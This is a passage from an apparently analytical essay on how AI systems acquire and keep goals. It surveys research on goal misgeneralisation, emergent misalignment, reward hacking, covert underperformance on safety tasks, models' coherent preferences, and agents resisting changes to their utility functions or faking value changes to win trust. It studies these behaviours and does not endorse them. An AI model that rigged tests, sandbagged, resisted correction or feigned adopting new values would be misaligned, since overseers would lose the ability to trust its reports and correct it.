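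He contrasts this with accident. In an example from Aristotle, a man goes to the market to buy vegetables and happens to meet someone who owes him money and repays him. Neither had planned the meeting. An AI system may likewise behave as if it had an instrumental goal because its training, a user's request and the place where it is running happen to combine in an unanticipated way. The distinction is useful for the inference from emergence because we can predict a hypothetically necessary instrumental goal from the imposed end and the circumstances, whereas an accident gives us little reason to expect the same behaviour elsewhere.

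Fourie concludes that instrumental goals are features that people can manage but not eliminate. That seems right for complex systems in general but too strong for particular goals. Calling these goals "necessary" also overstates many cases, since the coffee robot can often fetch the coffee without touching its switch, and disabling the switch only improves its odds. Whether an instrumental goal is necessary depends on the final goal, the surroundings and the length of the task, so changing any of these can make it unnecessary.

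One of Fourie's suggestions, shortening the period over which a system plans, shows how this could work. Suppose the coffee robot has a 1% chance of being switched off in each hour, and disabling the switch still lowers its score by 0.02. On a one-hour errand the risk is 0.01, so the robot leaves the switch alone even without a penalty. On a ten-hour errand the risk is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.096, so it disables the switch.

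## Goals acquired in training

The coffee robot reaches its new goal by planning how to achieve one its designers wrote, but training can produce a goal without any planning. Training adjusts a network until it scores well on the training examples, but many policies may score equally well on them and behave differently elsewhere. In that case, the objective doesn't determine which one the network learns.

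### Two policies with the same score

Suppose engineers train an agent to play a video game in which a coin always lies at the right-hand end of the level. The agent gets a reward of 10 for touching the coin and nothing for anything else. It could learn to look for the coin or to go right. Either policy earns 10 on every training level, so the reward doesn't favour one over the other.

Now suppose the engineers put the coin in a random place in 2% of the levels, and an agent that simply goes right runs into half of those coins by accident. The average rewards are

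look for the coin: 10

go right: 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 0.5 × 10 = 9.9

The difference is only 1%, but it gives the training procedure something to work with.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, a platform game with enemies and obstacles. A program generated the levels, so the agent could not succeed by memorising a few of them. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers then moved it to random places within the agent's reach, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

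Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what the reward measured. This differs from exploiting a flaw in the reward. The reward in CoinRun was exactly what the researchers intended, and the agent earned little of it once they moved the coin.

To test whether the agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through every time. Yet the agent's value function, its learned estimate of future reward, was highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was in view did not discernibly affect the estimate. The part of the agent that chose actions and the part that estimated reward had learned different substitutes for the coin.

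Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper, reports that a different algorithm learned the right goal by continuing to learn on the new levels without any information about reward. The mistake is therefore easy to fix once someone notices that the coin is always at the end of the level in training, but a more complicated environment may contain many such correlations that no one notices.

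The agent learned to go right because doing so earned the full reward on every training level the researchers supplied, though nobody explicitly programmed it to go right. Someone who knew how the levels were laid out could have identified this in advance as one of the policies that training might produce.

Whether "going right" was a goal is less clear. As with the robot that fires at blue things, a description without a goal, "it moves right and jumps over whatever is in the way", predicts the agent's behaviour about as well as "it wants to be on the right". Another of the experiments provides better evidence of a goal. The researchers trained a simulated mouse in mazes with cheese always in the top right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went to that corner. Because the mazes differed, it had to reach the corner by different routes, which meets the outcome account's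 criterion for a goal.

In a third game, the agent earned reward only by opening chests, and keys were useful only because each chest used one up. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were now useless. Occasionally it even spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed what it was already carrying.

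Langosco and colleagues also tested a formal version of the prediction account. They compared how well two kinds of hypothesis predict an agent's path. One is that the agent is trying to reach a particular square, and the other is that it follows a fixed rule with no target. When they moved the target in a small grid, one policy kept going to the old position. The test gave a probability of more than 99.9% that this policy was goal-directed. The probability was 7% for a policy that had memorised a route and failed when its starting point changed. The calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments, so researchers cannot simply run it on a language model.

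### From insecure code to bad advice

Language models can generalise in far more ways than an agent in a platform game. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training it further on a narrow set of examples. In each example, a user asked for help with code, and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw that the user had not asked for and was not warned about.

The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" It sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, and this rose to 65% when the researchers made the prompts look more like coding tasks. These figures come from *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers. Betley and colleagues called the effect *emergent misalignment*,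 and *Nature* published a later version of the original work in 2026.

The effect disappeared in two controls. In the first, the assistant answered the same requests with secure code, and the model did not become broadly misaligned, so fine-tuning on code alone was not the cause. In the second, the assistant gave the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. The model trained on these examples did not seem to become broadly misaligned either. Betley and colleagues suggested that one can explain the assistant's behaviour in these examples without assuming that it intends harm.

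As in the coin example, the training data fit more than one solution. A model can reproduce the original examples by becoming an assistant that puts flaws in code or by becoming one that harms people generally. According to Dubiński and colleagues, later work has found that the narrow and broad solutions correspond to different directions in the network's internal activity, and that fine-tuning produces the broad one by default. Other researchers have found internal features that correspond to a "misaligned persona" and control the effect.

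The model's earlier training also matters. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used models' internal activity on the test questions before narrow fine-tuning to predict how aligned their answers would be afterwards. They also varied the learning schedule to look for a model that fitted the training data at least as well but behaved better in general, and found no strong case of one.

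Other groups have reproduced emergent misalignment in smaller models trained on bad advice, and in models that reason before they answer. The second control has held up less well. Dubiński and colleagues retested it, along with two proposed remedies, which were to mix harmless conversations into the insecure code and to train on harmless conversations afterwards. They asked each model ordinary questions, then asked the same questions with a harmless cue that resembled the training data. For the remedies, the cue was an instruction to format the answer like code. For the control, it was a note that the user was preparing materials for a class. The percentages are misaligned answers:

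| Fine-tuning data | Model | Ordinary questions | With a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | About 0% | 0.41% |
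| Insecure code for a legitimate purpose | GPT-4o | About 0% | 0.3% |
| Insecure code for a legitimate purpose | GPT-4.1 | About 0% | 7.1% |

So the control holds for GPT-4o, the model in the original experiment, but not for GPT-4.1. The harmless conversations seem to have had the same limitation as the coins at the end of the level. They ruled out a model that is malicious everywhere, but not one that is malicious only when a prompt looks like code. Training on harmless conversations afterwards worked much better than mixing them in, though a trace of the malicious behavior remained.

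The cues can be hard to guess. In another experiment, 20% of the training data consisted of fish recipes that included poison, and the rest were ordinary recipes without fish. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to someone who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the person was bored on a fishing trip. A developer who didn't know about the fish recipes would be unlikely to try that question.

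Someone who searched the insecure code for extremist opinions would have found none, and might have concluded that the model would not express any. That conclusion would have been wrong, so we can't infer that a model won't do something because it wasn't "programmed" to, even if "programmed" means learned from the data supplied, at least if we count only the fine-tuning data. The objective favoured insecure code and contained nothing about Nazis. The model probably learned the opinions earlier, from a much larger body of text, and the fine-tuning made it more likely to express them.

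I would call the result a tendency, not a goal. Describing the model as answering like a malicious assistant predicts its answers on many topics better than describing it as writing insecure code. But the answers don't consistently favor any one outcome, most answers to ordinary questions were harmless, and a change of format could triple the share of misaligned answers. If such a model were asked for its one wish and named world domination, that answer would fit the character of a malicious assistant. Researchers would have to give the model tasks to find out whether it pursued anything.

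### When cheating earns reward

Few developers would deliberately train a model to write insecure code, but a model can learn to cheat in ordinary training. In *reward hacking*, a system earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. For example, a coding model might rig a test to pass instead of fixing the program. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that models that learned to reward hack in a realistic training setup at Anthropic also became misaligned in other ways.

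The researchers then gave the models standard safety training, which bases reward on people's ratings of chat-like conversations. According to Dubiński and colleagues, this eliminated the misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the models worked as agents. The models could apparently behave well in conversation, the only setting the safety training had covered, and still behave badly in other work.

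Training prompts that said hacking was allowed were more effective, reducing misalignment in other situations by 75 to 90%. These are relative figures, so a fall from 40% to 10% and a fall from 4% to 1% are both 75% reductions. The comparison is still informative because hacking continued to earn reward and only the prompt's description of it had changed. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that models learn from ordinary text to associate cheating with other kinds of bad behaviour, and that permission breaks the association. Anthropic has since begun using this technique, called *inoculation prompting*, to train Claude.

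Whether inoculation works depends on how it is done. When MacDiarmid and colleagues took existing records of hacking, added the permission afterwards and trained a model on them, the model still became misaligned, especially in agent tasks. Dubiński and colleagues also found misalignment in a model they had trained to give wrong answers to trivia questions, under a prompt that instructed it to do so. With the same prompt, the model later gave misaligned answers to 21.6% of unrelated questions if another model had written the training answers, and to 11.6% if it had written them itself. In a different model, training on answers that came with written reasoning reduced the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%.

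They also inoculated a model against imitating Hitler by training it under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character." After training, the model almost never claimed to be Hitler without that instruction but nearly always did with it. Some versions also did so when told *never* to adopt unexpected characters. The instruction had become a trigger, and so had other sentences that shared a few of its words.

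In MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment, the reward directly favoured the hack, so it is unsurprising that the models learned it. The reward did not directly favour the rest of the misbehaviour, most of which disappeared when the models were given permission to hack, which changed what hacking implied. This is better evidence about goals than the answers to Betley's questions, because some of the tests gave the models tasks to carry out. The most plausible candidate for a goal is a high score, which researchers could test by making the hack no longer raise the score, as with the agent that deleted tests.

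OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reported that the company's GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so, and that the gap had grown during reinforcement learning for reasons the company could not identify.

### Coherent preferences

A model may also have preferences that nobody planned, even if nobody has trained it on bad examples. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such preferences in 23 language models, using a list of 500 outcomes that ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. They asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question several times, with the outcomes in both orders.

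They then looked for a utility function that would account for the answers. Each outcome o gets an average utility μ(o) and a variance σ²(o), which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average utility 1 higher than y and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The better such a function predicts choices that the researchers held back, the more coherent the model's preferences are.

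The fit improved as models became larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. A simple probe could also estimate an outcome's utility from the network's internal activity. This result meets part of the representation account but doesn't show that the activity steers what the model does.

Some of the preferences were disturbing. By Mazeika and colleagues' estimate, GPT-4o traded roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and placed its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They calculated this by fitting curves of the form U(N) = a ln N + b, where N might be the number of lives saved in a certain country. If a = 1 for two countries and b is 2.3 lower for the first, ten lives in the first are worth one in the second, since ln 10 is about 2.3. Larger models were also more averse to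 having their preferences changed, but most of them strongly disfavoured gaining power by coercion.

Nobody specified these exchange rates, and it is hard to see why a developer would have rewarded them. Mazeika and colleagues suspect they come from the training text, because different companies' models learn from much the same text and their preferences become more alike as the models grow.

### How stable the preferences are

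Critics often object that a model's preferences change when someone rewords the question, and in some tests they do. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025), for instance, reports that models answer inconsistently when asked about moral preferences in several phrasings. But Mazeika and colleagues' results held up under translation into seven languages, rephrasing and the addition of irrelevant text, as Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*. The more serious objections concern the answers a model may give, the task it is doing and the outcomes themselves.

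Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives in different countries on two scales. When a four-point scale gave it no neutral option, it ranked some countries above others, much as before. When a five-point scale included "no preference", it chose that for every pair of countries. This greatly weakens the claim that the model would sacrifice ten Americans for one Japanese person. It doesn't show that the forced answers were meaningless, since Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that the model may deny such preferences when asked directly. A slight preference that appears only when a model has to choose could still matter if the model is used to make such choices.

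Trhlik and colleagues had five models choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and with no task. The broad order of 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts. For example, saving a life still ranked above receiving money. But 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and for a typical pair of outcomes the highest exchange rate was 2.47 times the lowest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death in six of seven world regions in the school essay, in two in the video script, and in none in the other contexts.

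These shifts are too systematic to be noise. In a related test of how one model ranked countries, changing the task made a significant difference in 37% of comparisons, while paraphrasing did so in 10%. The model may have somewhat different preferences for each kind of work, or it may be predicting what each audience wants to read. Trhlik and colleagues did not try to distinguish between these explanations.

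Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcome statements and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each, giving seven steps from least to most desirable. A model that prefers a statement to some alternative should also prefer a stronger version to that alternative. They compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives and checked whether the model ever chose a better version less often than a worse one. Win rates of 10, 20, 35, 50, 65, 75 and 90% would pass, but if the 65% were 48%, the series would fail because the fifth version would win less often than the fourth.

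On average, only 59.5% of the series passed. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning did best, at 80.1%. Yet when models compared two versions of the same statement directly, they picked the better one 97% of the time, so the failures weren't due to confusion about which version was better. Larger models did not always do better. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 passed 41% of the time and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini passed 54%. Reasoning raised these figures to 59% and 74%.

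The test is very strict, because one small dip in seven steps counts as failure. Most series rose overall, and a steadily rising curve fitted them well. Language models therefore seem to have preferences that are orderly on a large scale but unreliable in details such as an exchange rate between lives.

### Whether models work for what they prefer

People usually make an effort to get what they want. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models do too. They first repeated the preference test on seven models and found the same coherence, with fitted utilities predicting 94% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won.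 The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low.

Three other language models judged pairs of entries without knowing which outcome was at stake. Zhou and Ackerman also made other changes to the prompt, to check that the models could do better or worse work and that the judges would notice:

| Change to the prompt | How often judges preferred the result |
|---|---|
| A highly ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
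| An added appeal to do excellent work | 76.8% |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" in describing the writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance, and no model did reliably better for an outcome it preferred on any of the four tasks. The last figure shows that models did worse work when success would fund something harmful, so the lack of improvement can't be explained by models ignoring what a prompt says about consequences. A model might still treat an imaginary sponsor as a detail of the exercise, and a real reward could have more effect. But on this evidence the preferences are tendencies to choose one answer over another, and the models did not treat the preferred outcomes as goals to work towards.

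These tendencies can affect what models do, though. Zhou and Ackerman cite an earlier study in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) compares what models say they prefer with what they choose, and finds only moderate coherence in their choices. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports that preferences inferred from a model's choices under uncertainty describe its later actions substantially better than its stated preferences do. A developer who worries that a model values some lives above others would therefore learn more from having it allocate scarce medicine in a realistic simulation than from asking it to compare countries.

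## Whether an agent would change a walled-off value function

Preventing the rest of a system from writing to its value function may not be enough to keep its goals the same, because an agent with a strong reason to change the function may look for a way past the protection. An agent with no such reason may leave the function alone even when nothing protects it. So to predict whether the goals will change, we need to know what the agent would choose to do as well as what it can do.

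### Access and motive

An agent has *access* to its value function if it has some way to change it, and a *motive* if it would choose to do so. Walling off the value function deals only with access, and often only with part of it. Read-only memory stops a household robot's software from overwriting its scoring rule, but a robot with hands might be able to replace the chip. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) mentions a humanoid robot that plugs itself into a computer terminal to patch its own code, and a Mars rover that damages its computer by driving into a rock. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) adds indirect routes, such as influencing the human operator.

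Everitt and colleagues think it would be hard to keep a highly intelligent agent from finding such routes, so they consider it more robust to build one that doesn't want to use them. To study motive separately from ability, they assume the agent can make any change to itself at any time. If an agent with that much access doesn't change its goals, a similar agent with less access shouldn't either.

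A value function can also change without the agent choosing to change it. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that an ideal agent will not choose to modify its utility function, but that the agent's own definition may include such modifications. If a robot's designers schedule a new scoring rule for next year, the rule will change whether or not the robot would have chosen that.

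### Learning facts and changing values

Suppose the coffee robot has a 90% chance of getting coffee from the kitchen and a 60% chance of getting it from a café. It heads for the kitchen, then learns that the machine there is broken, which cuts its chance there to 5%, so it goes to the café instead. The expected utility of going to the kitchen has fallen from 0.9 to 0.05, but coffee on the desk is still worth 1 and an empty desk is still worth 0. The robot has changed its beliefs and its plan without changing its utility function.

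*Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives an everyday parallel. If you learn that the shop has run out of orange juice, you expect less from a trip there, but you like orange juice as much as before.

The robot can also learn what its designers meant. Suppose U gives 1 for any coffee on the desk, and the robot finds out that the designers wanted drinkable coffee. It can now predict that a cup of cold coffee will annoy them, but the cup still scores 1. The discovery will change what the robot does only if it affects whether there will be coffee on the desk, for instance because annoyed designers tend to pour the coffee away. If U had given 1 for whatever the designers meant, the same discovery would have mattered a great deal, but only because they had written U that way.

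People don't separate beliefs and values this neatly. As the If Anyone Builds It page points out, someone who drives to the shop only to buy groceries may grow fond of the drive, and people have come to care about the victims of slavery after years of indifference. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to be messy too, in their own ways. The separation is therefore clearest for an agent with an explicit utility function. A language model may have fairly coherent preferences without any component that we could wall off.

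### Would an intelligent system correct the mistake?

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, argued that a truly intelligent system would notice if its goal conflicted with what its makers intended. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) discusses a machine programmed to maximise human pleasure that decides to put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure. Loosemore argued that a machine clever enough to do this against human resistance would know that its reasoning is fallible, because its concepts are vague, its probabilities may be wrong, and it sometimes has to cut short its search for a better plan.

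Its programmers would also be telling it that the plan came from a design error. To go ahead, it would have to treat its conclusion as beyond doubt while knowing that its conclusions can be wrong. Loosemore calls this assumption the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He predicts that the machine would notice the contradiction, redesign itself to weigh many considerations at once, and secure its "checking code", which compares its plans with what the programmers say they intended. In a longer version of the paper, he adds that a machine willing to ignore such a contradiction would have ignored others throughout its development, and so would never have become superintelligent.

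Rob Bensinger had replied to an earlier version of this argument. He accepted that a superintelligent system would understand what its makers wanted, but denied that understanding this would make the system pursue it. Programmers would still have to specify what counts as good values, even if they told the system to adopt good values once it was clever enough to understand them, because that instruction has to be in the code at the beginning, when the system isn't yet clever enough to interpret it. If they get the specification slightly wrong, the system will later use all its intelligence to pursue the wrong thing.

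A commenter on the longer version of Loosemore's *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* asked why a machine programmed to maximise B001, the benevolence in its code, would rewrite itself to maximise B002, the benevolence people had in mind. Loosemore answered that the question only repeated the standard position his paper had refuted.

But the paper doesn't answer the question, because it treats two kinds of error as one. If the machine has miscalculated how much pleasure the drip would cause, it has made a mistake by the standard of B001, and correcting it will help the machine achieve more B001. If the drip really would maximise B001, the plan contains no such mistake. The programmers' protests are then good evidence about B002, but the machine can believe everything they say and still expect just as much B001. Even if it doubts its own reasoning as much as Loosemore wants,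 it has no reason to change what it is trying to maximise.

Loosemore's checking code is more promising as a proposal for designers. He quotes Yudkowsky's objection that an AI meant to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code might rewire their brains, and asks why it would not have to check with them first. It would have to if every action must pass the check, but not if passing only adds to a score, because a large enough gain elsewhere could then outweigh it, as with the penalty for disabling the coffee robot's switch. Either way, the protection comes from what the designers built, not from intelligence alone.

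Bensinger's reply works best for a system whose programmers write its utility function separately from its knowledge of the world. In a language model, training shapes both what the model knows and how it responds to requests, and current models often do what people meant even when a request is poorly worded. So training can make a system act on people's intentions, at least in familiar situations. This behavior doesn't support Loosemore's prediction, because developers trained the models to behave this way and the models did not repair themselves.

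### Three ways to score the future

Everitt and colleagues used a mathematical model to study the question of motive. In one version, the agent acts on the world at every step and also chooses the utility function it will have at the next step, which can be the one it already has. Each utility function gives every step a number between 0 and 1, and the agent adds these up, multiplying by a discount rate γ for each step of delay. The highest possible total is 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9.

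They compare three kinds of agent. A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then:

E[u₂(h₁) + γu₃(h₂) + γ²u₄(h₃) + …]

Here E means the expected value, u₂ is the utility function the agent will have at step 2, and h₁ is everything that has happened up to the end of step 1. An *ignorant* agent and a *realistic* agent both score the whole future with the function they have now:

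E[u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + …]

The ignorant agent predicts that it will go on choosing actions as it does now, whatever changes it makes to itself, while the realistic agent takes into account that those changes will alter how it acts.

Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about each:

- For a hedonistic agent, it is optimal to switch to a function that always returns 1. The agent then expects the highest possible total, 1/(1 − γ), whatever happens in the world.
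- An ignorant agent is indifferent to changing itself, because no change affects its prediction. It may therefore damage itself by accident.
- If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, then at every later step it will choose an action that is as good, by its original utility function, as the one its original policy would have chosen.

The last theorem allows harmless changes, such as rewriting code to run faster. To prove it, suppose the agent considers a new policy that would act worse, by the original function, after some possible observation. The model gives every possible observation some chance of occurring, so the new policy has a lower expected score than the old one, and an optimal agent will not adopt it. Any policy it does adopt must therefore be optimal too, and the same reasoning applies at the next step.

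Hibbard (2011) had already argued in *Model-based Utility Functions* that, under some usual assumptions, agents would not choose to modify their utility functions. According to Everitt and colleagues, his proof shows only that at least one optimal agent does not modify itself. Their own proof covers every optimal realistic agent, even one that breaks ties arbitrarily.

The theorem about realistic agents depends on strong assumptions. The agent must choose perfectly and know how each change would affect its later behaviour. Its utility function must neither reward nor punish changes as such, and its observations must not depend on which changes it has made. The theorem also covers only situations that the agent reaches.

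Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification in this model. A policy determines the agent's next action from its whole history, so the agent can respond differently as its history grows without changing its policy. For example, when Samuel's checkers program changed its weights after a move, it was still following the learning procedure he had given it.

### An agent that makes paperclips

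Suppose an agent's present utility function counts paperclips. If it keeps this function, it will make 100 paperclips. It could instead switch to a function that always returns 1,000, but it would then have no reason to make paperclips and would make none. The three kinds of agent score the options as follows:

| Agent | Score for keeping the function | Score for switching | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
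| Hedonistic | 100 | 1,000 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 100 | 100 | Could do either |
| Realistic | 100 | 0 | Keeps it |

Dividing every score by 1,000 would bring them into Everitt and colleagues' range of 0 to 1 without changing any of the choices.

The hedonistic agent switches because it scores the outcome with the function it will have afterwards. The realistic agent can also foresee that it would rate everything at 1,000 after switching, but it doesn't switch because its present function counts paperclips and there wouldn't be any. The ignorant agent gives both options 100 because it wrongly expects to keep making paperclips after the switch.

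Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. A bug lets it type a command that sets its utility function to a constant 1. A hedonistic agent would use the command. A realistic agent would foresee that the change would leave it with no reason to play well, so it would go on playing chess.

This complicates the inference from walling off, because the wall matters most for hedonistic agents, which would benefit from getting through it and so have the strongest motive to try. A realistic agent hardly needs the wall, since it would not change its value function even if it could.

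A realistic agent's tendency to preserve its present value function is useful only if that function is good. If the designers want to correct a mistake in it, the agent will resist, for the reasons Omohundro gave. Everitt and colleagues add that if the agent is supposed to learn its utility function gradually, it will have an incentive to modify itself to stop learning. It may also stop exploring, since trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers its expected score in the short run.

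### Why not simply rewire the reward?

In 2015, a commenter in the forum thread *[LINK] Wait But Why—The AI Revolution Part 2* asked why a self-modifying AI would bother with the goal its makers gave it. The commenter loved mint chocolate ice cream, but only because eating it triggered a reward in the brain. With the power to rewrite that circuitry, the commenter would go straight for the reward. The argument later took this form:

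1. The AI is motivated by something.
2. That something is a component, or set of components, inside the AI.
3. The AI can modify it.
4. So the AI will find it easier to succeed by changing its criterion for success than by changing the world.

Other people in the thread replied that a final goal isn't a means to something else, so an AI whose final goal is to make paperclips doesn't make them in order to feel successful. One of them thought the commenter was generalising from human beings, who learn from reward, and that reward-maximising AI systems are only a special case. This person argued that a program can pursue a result without wanting a reward for it, and compared a paperclip maximiser to Google's search engine, which returns results that meet certain criteria without being motivated to find them.

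The theorems show that the two sides differ over which criterion the AI uses to judge the future. The commenter's first three premises are true of both the hedonistic agent and the realistic agent in the paperclip example, yet only the hedonistic agent switches. The third premise gives the AI access to its value function, but the conclusion also requires a motive to change it. The commenter therefore has to assume that the AI judges the future by its *later* criterion. If it does, the theorem about hedonistic agents proves the commenter right. If the AI uses its *present* criterion, as those who replied assumed, changing the criterion will usually count as failure.

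So each side was right about the kind of agent it had in mind. We can't infer how an actual machine compares possible futures from the fact that its goal is called "final" or that it can edit itself. Everitt and colleagues warn that many general AI systems are built around reinforcement learning, which they think creates an incentive for this kind of self-modification. But a trained policy doesn't necessarily calculate either of the sums above, so we would have to study how the system makes its choices.

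An AI can also appear to change its goal while its utility function stays the same. Suppose an AI has an internal memory unit that records its progress in making paperclips, and it raises the recorded number directly, which is a form of wireheading. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) argues that we should then conclude we were wrong about the AI's final goal, because it was trying to maximise the number all along and paperclips were only a means.

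One participant in the thread thought an AI that rewired its reward might still be dangerous, because it might try to control its surroundings so that nobody could interrupt the reward. Everitt and colleagues mention the same danger for hedonistic agents, which could come to care only about surviving, but say such an agent might equally not mind being shut down.

### Agents that choose imperfectly

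Real agents don't choose perfectly, and Tětek and colleagues show that the theorem about realistic agents does not survive even small errors. They consider an agent whose choices can fall short of the best available by up to ε in expected value. After t steps in which it could modify itself, the most it can have lost, compared with an unmodified agent in the same situation, is about

min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

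If ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.9, the possible loss is 0.01 at the first step, 0.08 at step 21, 0.68 at step 41 and 5.6 at step 61. By step 67 it reaches 10, which is everything the agent could have gained.

The loss can grow this much because the agent discounts the future. A loss of 5.6 at step 61 counts as only 5.6 × 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.01, when evaluated at the first step. An agent that tolerates errors of 0.01 may therefore accept a change to itself that will be disastrous later. The possible loss grows faster if the agent discounts the future more heavily.

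An agent that always chooses the action it judges best, but has slightly wrong information, does not deteriorate in this way. If its utility function is off by up to 0.01, the loss is at most about 0.2 with the same discount rate, however long it runs. The original error doesn't grow because the agent never accepts a change that looks bad by its almost correct standard.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect agent would do so badly. They also assume that no human can correct the agent. The result still matters for the inference from walling off, because the motive to preserve a goal may be strong in a perfect agent but unreliable in one that makes small mistakes about changing itself. Restricting an agent's access to its value function could therefore be worthwhile even if the agent means to keep its goal.

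### Changing a goal to be trusted

A realistic agent may have a good reason to change its utility function if others can see the change. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI that would benefit if Alice played "nice". It promises her a reward for doing so, but once she has played nice, it will gain nothing by keeping the promise. Alice foresees this and plays "mean".

Suppose the AI gets 10 if Alice plays nice and 0 if she plays mean. It promises to reward her for playing nice, but giving the reward would lower its utility by 3. Once she has played nice, it gets 7 by keeping the promise and 10 by breaking it, so it would break it. Alice knows this, so she plays mean and the AI gets 0. Now suppose the AI visibly changes its utility function so that breaking a promise lowers its utility by 5. It would then get 7 by keeping the promise and only 5 by breaking it, so Alice can trust it. She plays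 nice, and the AI gets 7. This outcome is also worth 7 under the original function, which therefore favours the change.

Alice responds to what she believes about the AI's function, so if she can tell a real change from a pretended one, the AI can't get the same response by keeping its original function and acting as if it had changed. Miller and colleagues expect three conditions to hold in most cases where an AI would want to change its utility function. The AI must expect to do better by its old function if it changes, it must care how other agents treat it, and others must be able to observe its utility function at least partly.

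Because of the last condition, this doesn't contradict Everitt and colleagues' theorem. The theorem assumes that the agent's changes to itself don't affect what it observes, but here they affect Alice's response. The paperclip agent would likewise switch functions if someone credibly offered to make 200 paperclips in return.

Miller and colleagues describe several other reasons an AI might change its value function. It might visibly make itself hate giving in to blackmail, so that blackmailers leave it alone. A paperclip maximiser that expected to meet enemies might make itself hate green paperclips, to trick the enemies into making them. They would do so to hurt it, but the extra paperclips would serve its original function.

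A series of changes can also defeat the original goal, even if the agent approves of each one at the time. In another of their examples, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance and agree to value both things equally. They then unexpectedly meet a more powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its values. They agree because, under their new value function, they expect the extra thumbtacks to make up for the lost paperclips. The former paperclip maximiser now wants to get rid of paperclips. It could have prevented this by making its first change rule out any later change its original function would reject, but its ally might then have trusted it less.

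These incentives are probably weak for an AI that is far more powerful than everyone around it, because it has little need for their trust. An AI would also often do better by faking a change, or by making one that secretly reverses later, than by changing permanently. Developers therefore can't treat an AI's claim to have adopted better values as proof.

### Could an agent reject its goal for good reasons?

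In the exceptions so far, the old goal still justifies the new one. The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig argues in *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020) that an AI could also revise its final goal because it had come to understand the world better. Omohundro and others reason that a rational agent will never change its final goal, which Totschnig calls the "finality argument".

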